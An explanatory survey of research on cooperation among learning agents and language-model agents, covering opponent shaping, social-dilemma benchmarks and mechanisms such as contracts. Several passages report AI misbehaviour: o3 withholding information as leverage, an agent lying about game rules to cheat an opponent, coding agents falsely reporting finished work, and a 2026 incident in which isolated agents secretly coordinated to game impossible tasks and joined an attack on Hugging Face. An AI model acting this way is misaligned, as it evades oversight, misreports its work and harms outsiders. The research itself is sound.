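Many algorithms follow the gradient, which is the direction of change in an agent's behaviour that raises its expected reward fastest. Anil's agent controls only *p*, and raising *p* by 0.1 lowers its expected reward by 0.1, whatever *p* and *q* are. Its gradient therefore points towards less cooperation. The same is true of Bala's agent, whose expected reward is 1 − *q* + 2*p*. If *p* and *q* both start at 0.5, each agent's expected reward is 1.5. It would be 1.6 if both agents moved to 0.6. But each agent gains by moving to 0.4 alone, and when both do so, the expected reward falls to 1.4 each. The agents continue taking such steps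 until neither cooperates at all.

Remembering past rounds can change the gradient. Suppose Bala's agent cooperates with probability *a* if Anil's agent cooperated in the last round and *b* if it defected. Anil's agent still gives up 1 now by cooperating, but it raises the probability that Bala's agent cooperates in the next round by *a* − *b*, and that cooperation is worth 2 to Anil's agent. With continuation probability δ, the gradient of Anil's agent points towards cooperation if 2δ(*a* − *b*) is more than 1. Against tit-for-tat, where *a* − *b* is 1, this holds whenever δ is above 1/2. But an untrained agent behaves roughly at random. If *a* and *b* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and δ is 0.9, *a* − *b* is large enough only about one time in ten.

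Training also tends to close the gap. Bala's agent would benefit from reciprocating mainly because this would teach Anil's agent to cooperate. A standard algorithm ignores that benefit because it treats the other agent's current behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Researchers call an agent that learns this way a naive learner. If Anil's agent doesn't yet respond to what Bala's agent does, Bala's agent earns more by cooperating less in every situation, so *a* and *b* both fall towards zero. Anil's agent then has even less reason to cooperate.

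### Early experiments

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied agents that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. All learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent. They had more trouble learning to play against each other, because each agent's behaviour kept changing while the other was learning about it. Agents that remembered more rounds and experimented for longer did best.

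In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate or defect with a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which agents must also learn how to carry out either choice over many moves. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam at each other. Firing itself earns no reward, but two hits remove an agent from the game for a while, which lets the other collect apples alone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer.

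In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. When Leibo and colleagues matched cooperative and defecting agents against each other, they found that both games could have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet agents with larger neural networks shot more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn, since aiming at a rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. More capable agents may therefore cooperate either more or less, depending on whether cooperation or defection is more complex.

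Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. A long future supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players retaliate against defection. In Gathering, however, the benefit of shooting a rival also comes later, as extra apples.

### Opponent shaping

If naive learners fail because they ignore each other's learning, an obvious remedy is to take it into account. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this, known as LOLA. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected rewards of Anil's and Bala's agents, and let *x* and *y* be the numbers that determine how each behaves. A naive learner changes *x* in the direction ∂V₁/∂*x*. A LOLA agent assumes that the other will take one naive learning step of size η, and it tries to maximise its own reward after that step. It therefore changes *x* in the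 direction

∂V₁/∂*x* + η · (∂V₁/∂*y*) · (∂²V₂/∂*x*∂*y*).

In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂*y* is how much Anil's agent gains when Bala's agent changes its behaviour. The last factor is how much Anil's agent can change the direction in which Bala's agent learns. In the one-off game this factor is zero, because the gradient of Bala's agent is −1 whatever Anil's agent does.

Memory makes shaping possible. Suppose Anil's agent now cooperates with probability *a* after Bala's agent cooperates and *b* after it defects. As Bala's agent cooperates more, its reward changes at a rate of −1 + 2δ(*a* − *b*). Anil's agent can make this rate positive by raising *a* or lowering *b*, so it has a selfish reason to start reciprocating.

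Foerster and colleagues tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the farmers' payoffs, each lowered by 3. Over 50 training runs, they reported an 81 per cent probability of tit-for-tat play for pairs of LOLA agents and 21 per cent for pairs of naive learners. The table shows average rewards per round from a further test, converted to the farmers' payoffs.

| Reward to the agent in the row | Other is naive | Other uses LOLA |
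|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA agent** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever of the two learning methods the other agent uses, so choosing between them isn't itself a prisoner's dilemma. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumed that the other agent used LOLA, gained nothing by trying to exploit a LOLA agent.

An outsider can use the same look-ahead to get players to cooperate. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baumann gave a planning agent the power to hand out extra rewards and penalties, which it chose by anticipating how the players would learn from them. Players that otherwise learned to defect now learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, but in others they needed it permanently.

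LOLA has serious limitations, though. In its basic form, it needs access to the other agent's internal parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating these from the other agent's moves. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time with full access, but only about 60 per cent with estimates. The method also assumes that the other agent is naive, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that LOLA is impractical for large language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

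### How attempts at extortion can lead to cooperation

Later methods let an agent learn how others learn, instead of building in an assumption about it. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, treated a long series of games, during which the other agent keeps updating, as a single game. Their agent sees the history of the whole series and is trained to maximize its total reward across it. It can therefore learn that an action that lowers its reward now can raise it later by changing how its partner behaves. It doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule.

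Against a naive learner, an agent with this skill profits most from extortion. It cooperates just often enough to teach its partner to cooperate, then exploits that cooperation. But when two such agents meet, each pressures the other to cooperate more, and both can end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues concluded that agents should train with a mixture of partners. Naive partners give them a reason to move away from constant defection, and skilled partners make exploitation unprofitable.

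Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a simpler way to produce the same effect. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against other learning agents and half against opponents with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game. Researchers call this kind of adaptation, in which the agent's behaviour changes while its parameters stay the same, in-context learning.

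With this mixture, both of the learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried led to cooperation between learning agents. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told who their partner was. To explain this, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

- An agent that trained only against the fixed opponents learned to identify each one and play the best reply to it.
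- A new agent that trained against this adaptable agent learned to extort it. With one of the algorithms, it earned about 2.25 a round in the farmers' payoffs, more than the 2 it would have got from mutual cooperation.
- When two extortionists then trained against each other, each adapted to the other's pressure during the game, and further training strengthened the resulting cooperation.

The last step was unreliable with the more standard of the two algorithms, since some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. The agents also defected heavily against fixed opponents, unless those opponents played somewhat like tit-for-tat.

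### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on three two-player social dilemmas. All of the models became greedy, even though they had already been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation and might have been expected to do better than agents that start from nothing.

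In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Since both get the winning hand equally often, they earn most if they report their hands honestly and give the coins to whoever has it. After ordinary training, the models reported their hands honestly but asked for all the coins.

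Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that avoids LOLA's heavy computation. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the agent would otherwise expect. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the strength of reinforcement in round *t* is

A₁(*t*) + βγ · A₂(*t*) · (discounted sum of A₁ in earlier rounds).

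A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β is the weight on the new term. The term reinforces actions that benefit the other agent when the learner has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other agent when it has done worse, so the learner learns to reciprocate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends this to any number of other agents by summing the term over them.

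The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The "cooperative" agents trained on the two players' combined reward.

| Reward to the agent in the row | Against greedy | Against cooperative | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Cooperative** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

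Greedy agents do very well against cooperative ones but gain little against Advantage Alignment. Piche and colleagues trained new agents only to maximize their own earnings against a fixed opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The new agent learned to cooperate when the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent.

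Every run without the extra term ended in greedy play, as did two of the eight runs with it. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

Shaping can also make a language model an effective exploiter. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated games. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended up earning 1 each per round, the payoff for mutual defection. When one model instead learned to shape the other, it earned 3.96 and its partner only 0.10. In the stag hunt, where neither player gains by exploiting the other, shaping helped both. Nine in ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while pairs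 with one shaper consistently learned to hunt stag. The models could only choose between two actions, so these results don't show how shaping would work in conversation.

### Does cooperation survive unfamiliar partners?

Agents that learn together may cooperate only because they have adapted to each other. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against separately trained greedy and cooperative ones, but paired each Advantage Alignment agent only with itself. Their results therefore don't show whether two such agents from separate training runs would cooperate.

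In a broader test, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to discover a learning rule called DUOS, which they describe in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They rewarded the rule based on the total earnings of an agent using it over a long series of matches. They trained it with partners that included copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies. An agent using the rule sees only its own payoffs and both players' moves.

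In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents both cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds, rising to almost 100 per cent by the end. Pairs whose rules came from different training runs did similarly well. But against a naive learner, a DUOS agent cooperated in only 16 per cent of the final rounds, while its partner cooperated in 93 per cent. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the DUOS agent fixed at its final strategy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. Its earlier cooperation therefore came from the way the DUOS agent kept changing its behaviour.

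Lee and colleagues also held tournaments between DUOS and earlier methods. DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, although six of its eight opponents outscored it in their matches against it. It did less well in chicken, which it played with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. It mostly crashed against two earlier shaping methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, because neither side swerved. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS may have learned mainly to exploit others because they had trained only against naive learners. M-FOS agents trained this way also scored poorly against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. After different training, in which two M-FOS agents played each other more and more often, they cooperated almost from the first match.

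These tournaments did not include Advantage Alignment. It had failed a test in which Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce its published results with small networks and the original settings.

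## Do language-model agents cooperate with one another?

The language models in the previous section became greedy when researchers trained them on the rewards of a game. Other researchers have tested models as released, without such training. They set the models up as language-model agents, which act on their own towards an assigned goal, and let several interact. An agent in such a test may fail to cooperate because helping would leave it worse off. But it may also withhold help even when giving it has no downside, or try to cooperate and do it badly.

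### When cooperation is costly

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues built an early test called GovSim, in which five copies of the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents catch 50 tons a month between them, the lake refills every month, and each agent has 120 tons after a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20. Yet an agent that holds back gives up part of its own catch. A ton left in the lake becomes two tons by the next month, but if all five share these equally, the agent that left it gets back only 0.4. The other two versions use the same arithmetic, with shepherds sharing a pasture and factory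 owners polluting a river.

Among 15 models, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the others never sustained it for the full year, and some, including Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku, used it all up in the first month of every run.

These agents may have lacked foresight more than goodwill. They kept the resource going much longer when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also states how much the agents can take before the resource starts to shrink. Since the prompt included this figure, the improvement suggests that many agents had not worked out the consequences of their own catch. But selfishness could still do damage. When a newcomer told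 to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

If models failed to cooperate only because of poor foresight, models that reason more carefully should cooperate more. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models from the same companies. In its public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or contribute them. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally among all four players, so a contributor got back 50 points from their own 100. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them up so that a partner received 200. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-off games.

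| | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking** | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning may not have caused the large drops, because most of these pairs also differ in how their developers trained them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model in these pairs tested with its reasoning both on and off, and it cooperated almost as often either way. But when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest".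 So longer reasoning can lead a model to defect, but does not always do so.

In one-off games, o1 mostly gave the textbook answer, which is to defect. Defecting reduced group earnings when groups of four played ten rounds together. Groups of GPT-4o agents cooperated almost all the time, while groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 more so, and cooperation ended below 50 per cent. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

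Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put them into a common project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result among the members. Before each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and one without this option.

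The four ordinary models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average and never gave 5 or less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 or less 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview did so 51 per cent of the time. But more reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions. On average, o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although it free-rode most often at the high setting. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run, so they may be partly due to chance.

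Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did in the experiment this one was based on, where they contributed 18.3 on average. Like every other model, however, it rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite.

The details of a game can greatly affect how much a model cooperates. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-off games, but gave an average of 14.3 of its 20 tokens in the repeated game with rewards and punishments. More recent models also tend to defect in the CoopEval benchmark when they have no contract, reputation record or similar mechanism to support cooperation.

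### When helping costs nothing

An agent that defects in a public goods game keeps its own points. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this motive for defecting. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required several pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request any piece and send any piece they had. Sending was free, and the sender kept a copy. An agent's own revenue depended only on the tasks it completed, so it lost nothing when another agent succeeded. The researchers instructed all agents to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

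A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it could. To find out why models fell short of this, Yadav and colleagues let a program take over either the requests or the answers. When the program sent the requests, the agents mainly had to share what they knew, and when it answered them, the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit their work. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204. The last two columns show the results when the prompt spelled out the best procedure, and when agents received a bonus worth 10 per cent of a task for each piece of information they shared.

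| | No help | Program sends requests | Program answers requests | Procedure spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

OpenAI's three models completed more than 90 per cent of the maximum when a program shared the information for them, so they were able to do the work. Their main problem was failing to share the information themselves. The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for o3, which planned in 39 per cent of its private notes to hold information back or use it as leverage. It called one piece a "great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

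The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Without any help, it answered 95 per cent of the requests it received. Its score fell sharply only when the program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the model may have failed to keep up.

The instructions were to maximise everyone's revenue, and bargaining over information that agents lose nothing by sharing only delays the work. Withholding it could make sense over 20 rounds for an agent that cared only about its own revenue, because it might trade what it knows for what it needs.

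The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while spelling out the procedure helped GPT-5 mini most. Neither had much effect on the models that already shared. Yadav and colleagues also hid the agents' revenues from one another, in case comparisons made them competitive. This raised the output of o3, GPT-5 mini and o3-mini by between 22 and 49 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent, perhaps because it had used the revenue figures to coordinate.

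General ability did not predict performance across the eight models in the experiment. That is too few models to rule out a connection, but o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini.

### When agents try to work together

Willing agents can still be bad at working together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their changes merged into a program that passed the tests for both features.

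Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in adding two features about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both itself. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions but had no significant effect on their success. The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines, especially if the first message contained a plan. However, two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one case, they never discussed what values their code should use.

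To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and sorted them into three groups:

- **Wrong expectations (42 per cent).** One agent explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it weren't doing it.
- **Broken commitments (32 per cent).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged program didn't contain it.
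- **Poor communication (26 per cent).** Agents left questions unanswered or failed to pass on information that their partner needed.

These agents gained nothing by breaking their promises, unlike the farmer who promises to return a day's help and then doesn't. They also couldn't see each other's changes, so they had to take every report on trust, whereas an agent working alone could see all of its code. A way to check a partner's work might therefore help more than a penalty for broken promises.

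*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents moved around a simulated house, where each knew different things and could send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts. Yet when asked directly what another agent knew, they answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average. Many agents could therefore describe what a partner knew but did not act on it.

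The zero is partly due to the choice of tasks, most of which Juneja and colleagues based on ones that leading models had already failed. On the easier half, Gemini Pro succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 18 per cent. Gemini Pro's success rate was 53 per cent when all agents had the same goal and 22 per cent when each also had a private one. The difference was much smaller for the other models.

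### Agents that gave up their own success

Agents cooperated far more in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task, and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had received impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

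METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes agents that risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group. One agent still had a very large budget left and doubted the trade was worthwhile, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

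The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent abandoned an experiment after deciding the risk to its own task was too high. The agents also had much to gain from one another's work, since a general way to get a passing score would have helped them all. METR had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. According to the analysis, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping others or returning a favour.

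The lack of free-riding is also less certain than it seems. METR studied only agents that had exchanged messages, so its data would not include an agent that found the messages and carried on alone. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they described as often unreliable.

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggested three explanations for the agents' sacrifices. The agents may have given in to pressure because their training made them agreeable. They may have picked up the behaviour from human writing about solidarity and sacrifice. Or their developers may have trained them in groups and rewarded shared success. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses, and we can't tell from the incident which is right.

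Language-model agents can coordinate on a large scale. In one case, they divided up the work, passed notes to their successors and agreed on who could change shared files. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They didn't always coordinate well, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. The agents' cooperation served them at the expense of outsiders, as it does when two petrol stations both keep their prices high.

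### Doubts about testing language models in games

The points in a game may not reflect what a language model is trying to achieve, since it has no obvious use for them. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own points, as it did for GovSim's selfish newcomer, defection may only show that the model follows instructions. The two 2025 studies of reasoning models avoided this by giving the models no goal. But then a model has to guess what the experimenter wants, and different models may reach different answers. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama 3.3 70B also mentioned its own payoff, but argued for contributing everything because this would raise the project's earnings.

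Models' training data also includes discussions of these games. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook answer, which is weak evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Agents whose cooperation declined were 32 percentage points more likely than increasingly cooperative ones to justify their choices in terms of Nash equilibrium. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether recall mattered by changing the game's numbers and retelling it as a story. Llama 3.3 70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the other models. Recall is less of a concern in the information-sharing and coding experiments, which don't resemble a textbook game.

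A model may behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it. Li and Shirado began their prompts by telling the model that it was taking part in a study, so some of GPT-4o's generosity may have been an attempt to make a good impression. This explanation is less likely for the cooperation at OpenAI, where the agents knew their work would be scored but weren't supposed to be in contact at all.

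Most of these experiments also paired copies of one model. Copies tend to reason alike, which may help them understand each other, so the results may not carry over to agents from different companies.

The models change quickly. Piatti and colleagues tested models available in early 2024, and the reasoning models in the two public goods studies came out between late 2024 and early 2025. o3 was about a year old when the information-sharing study appeared in April 2026. CooperBench tested GPT-5 in January 2026, and six months later OpenAI was already running GPT-5.6 Sol in the test where the attack on Hugging Face began.

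## How much of the gap do reputation, mediators and contracts close?

Most recent language models defect in a one-off social dilemma when told to earn as much as they can. One remedy is to change the situation rather than their goals. A cooperation mechanism is something added to an interaction to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. Repetition is one such mechanism, but it works only if the same partners keep meeting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with reputation records, mediators and contracts, which can work between strangers.

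### A public record

Suppose Anil farms next to a different neighbour each season, and everyone can look up what he did before. He has a reason to cooperate even with someone he will never meet again, because later neighbours will treat him according to his record. This is called indirect reciprocity. In a simple version, all farmers start in good standing, and a farmer who defects against someone in good standing loses his own for ever. Two farmers in good standing cooperate, and any other pair defects. Anil faces the same trade-off as against grim trigger, so cooperation is again an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 1/2.

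For this to work, the record has to show why a farmer defected. Suppose it shows only who defected, and any defection ruins a reputation. Anil meets a known cheat, who is sure to defect. If Anil defects too, he gets 1 instead of 0, but he ruins his reputation and gets 1 less in every later season. When the continuation probability is above 1/2, he does better to cooperate and let the cheat exploit him, so the threat of punishment isn't credible. A fuller record solves this by showing that Anil's partner had cheated others first.

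### A mediator

A mediator is a third party that can choose on a farmer's behalf. Suppose its rule is public: if both farmers delegate to it, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for the farmer who delegated. The table shows Anil's payoff.

| | Bala delegates | Bala cooperates | Bala defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anil delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Anil cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
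| **Anil defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never gives Anil less than defecting does, and it gives him 1 more if Bala delegates too. He has to trust the mediator, but not Bala. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though, because if Bala defects, Anil gets 1 whether or not he delegates.

### A contract

Now suppose the farmers sign a contract under which anyone who defects alone pays the other an amount *t*.

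| | Bala cooperates | Bala defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Anil defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If Bala cooperates, Anil gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If Bala defects, Anil gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and therefore dominant, if *t* is more than 1. Both farmers then cooperate and nobody pays. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium once they have signed, but they can still both refuse to sign, since neither gains by signing alone.

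### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued for such private deals in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops. He pointed out that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the crops hurts the cattle-raiser.

Suppose only Anil sprays, which is worth 1 to him and costs Bala 2. If Anil has the right to spray, Bala can pay him 1.5 to stop, and both are better off by 0.5. If Bala has the right to an unpolluted field, Anil would have to pay at least 2 for permission, which is more than spraying is worth to him. Either way, he doesn't spray. If spraying were worth 3 to Anil, he would spray in both cases. The law affects who pays whom, but not whether the farmers reach the efficient outcome.

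Economists later turned this argument into the Coase theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, rational agents will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at first, provided that transactions cost nothing. A stronger claim is that they will use resources in the same way whoever holds the rights at first. This also requires, roughly, that people's wealth does not affect how much they are willing or able to pay.

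Free transactions are a strong assumption, because the parties must be able to find each other, negotiate, write down the terms and enforce them at no cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that private information can also stop them from agreeing on a price.

### When offers of payment backfire

Even free transactions, full information and perfect enforcement may not be enough for cooperation. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000), players first make binding offers to pay one another depending on what each does, and then play the game. Players can make these offers without anyone else's consent.

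Suppose Anil and Bala can each spend 5 on a street lamp. The first lamp is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

| | Bala buys a lamp | Bala doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil buys a lamp** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Anil doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each offers to pay the other 2 for buying a lamp, neither can do better than to buy one, and each ends up with 2. But if Bala offers 2, Anil can do better by promising Bala 1.1 for every lamp that either of them buys. Buying a lamp himself would then cost Anil an extra 1.1, which commits him not to buy one. Bala gets 0.1 by buying a lamp and 0 otherwise, so only Bala buys one. Anil ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but their total falls from 4 to 3.

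Either of them could get almost 3 by being the only one to make offers. Neither will settle for less, but the two lamps are worth only 4 in total after costs. Jackson and Wilkie proved that no equilibrium in this example is efficient.

The result depends on the payoffs. In the farmers' dilemma, Anil could pay Bala just over 1 to cooperate and then defect himself, but he would end up with just under 2, which is no better than what he gets from mutual cooperation. By Jackson and Wilkie's condition, voluntary offers can therefore support cooperation in this game.

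A third party also helps. With two players, one can cancel the other's self-imposed penalty by promising to refund it. If the penalty also goes to a third person, cancelling it costs more than it brings in. Jackson and Wilkie proved that with three or more players, offers can support any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game. The third person needs no stake in the game and can simply hold a deposit. Another solution is a contract that both parties must sign and that forbids further side deals. *Alternate contracts for side payments* proved that taking turns to make offers is in one sense more efficient than making them simultaneously.

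### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues used four games. Two were the farmers' dilemma and the irrigation-channel game, with the payoffs given earlier. The third was a trust game in which the sender and the receiver choose at the same time. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by charging 5, but each gains by charging slightly less than the other, so they end up at 2.

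The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They were told to maximise their own points. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the agents could see the last three rounds. With mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design. Every combination of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners kept changing. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

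Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If every agent prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and reputation, the result also assumes that the future matters enough, and the full result for reputation requires the fuller kind of record. The theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria, such as one in which all the agents defect and reject every contract.

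The table shows the results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The figures for each game are converted from the reported average points.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
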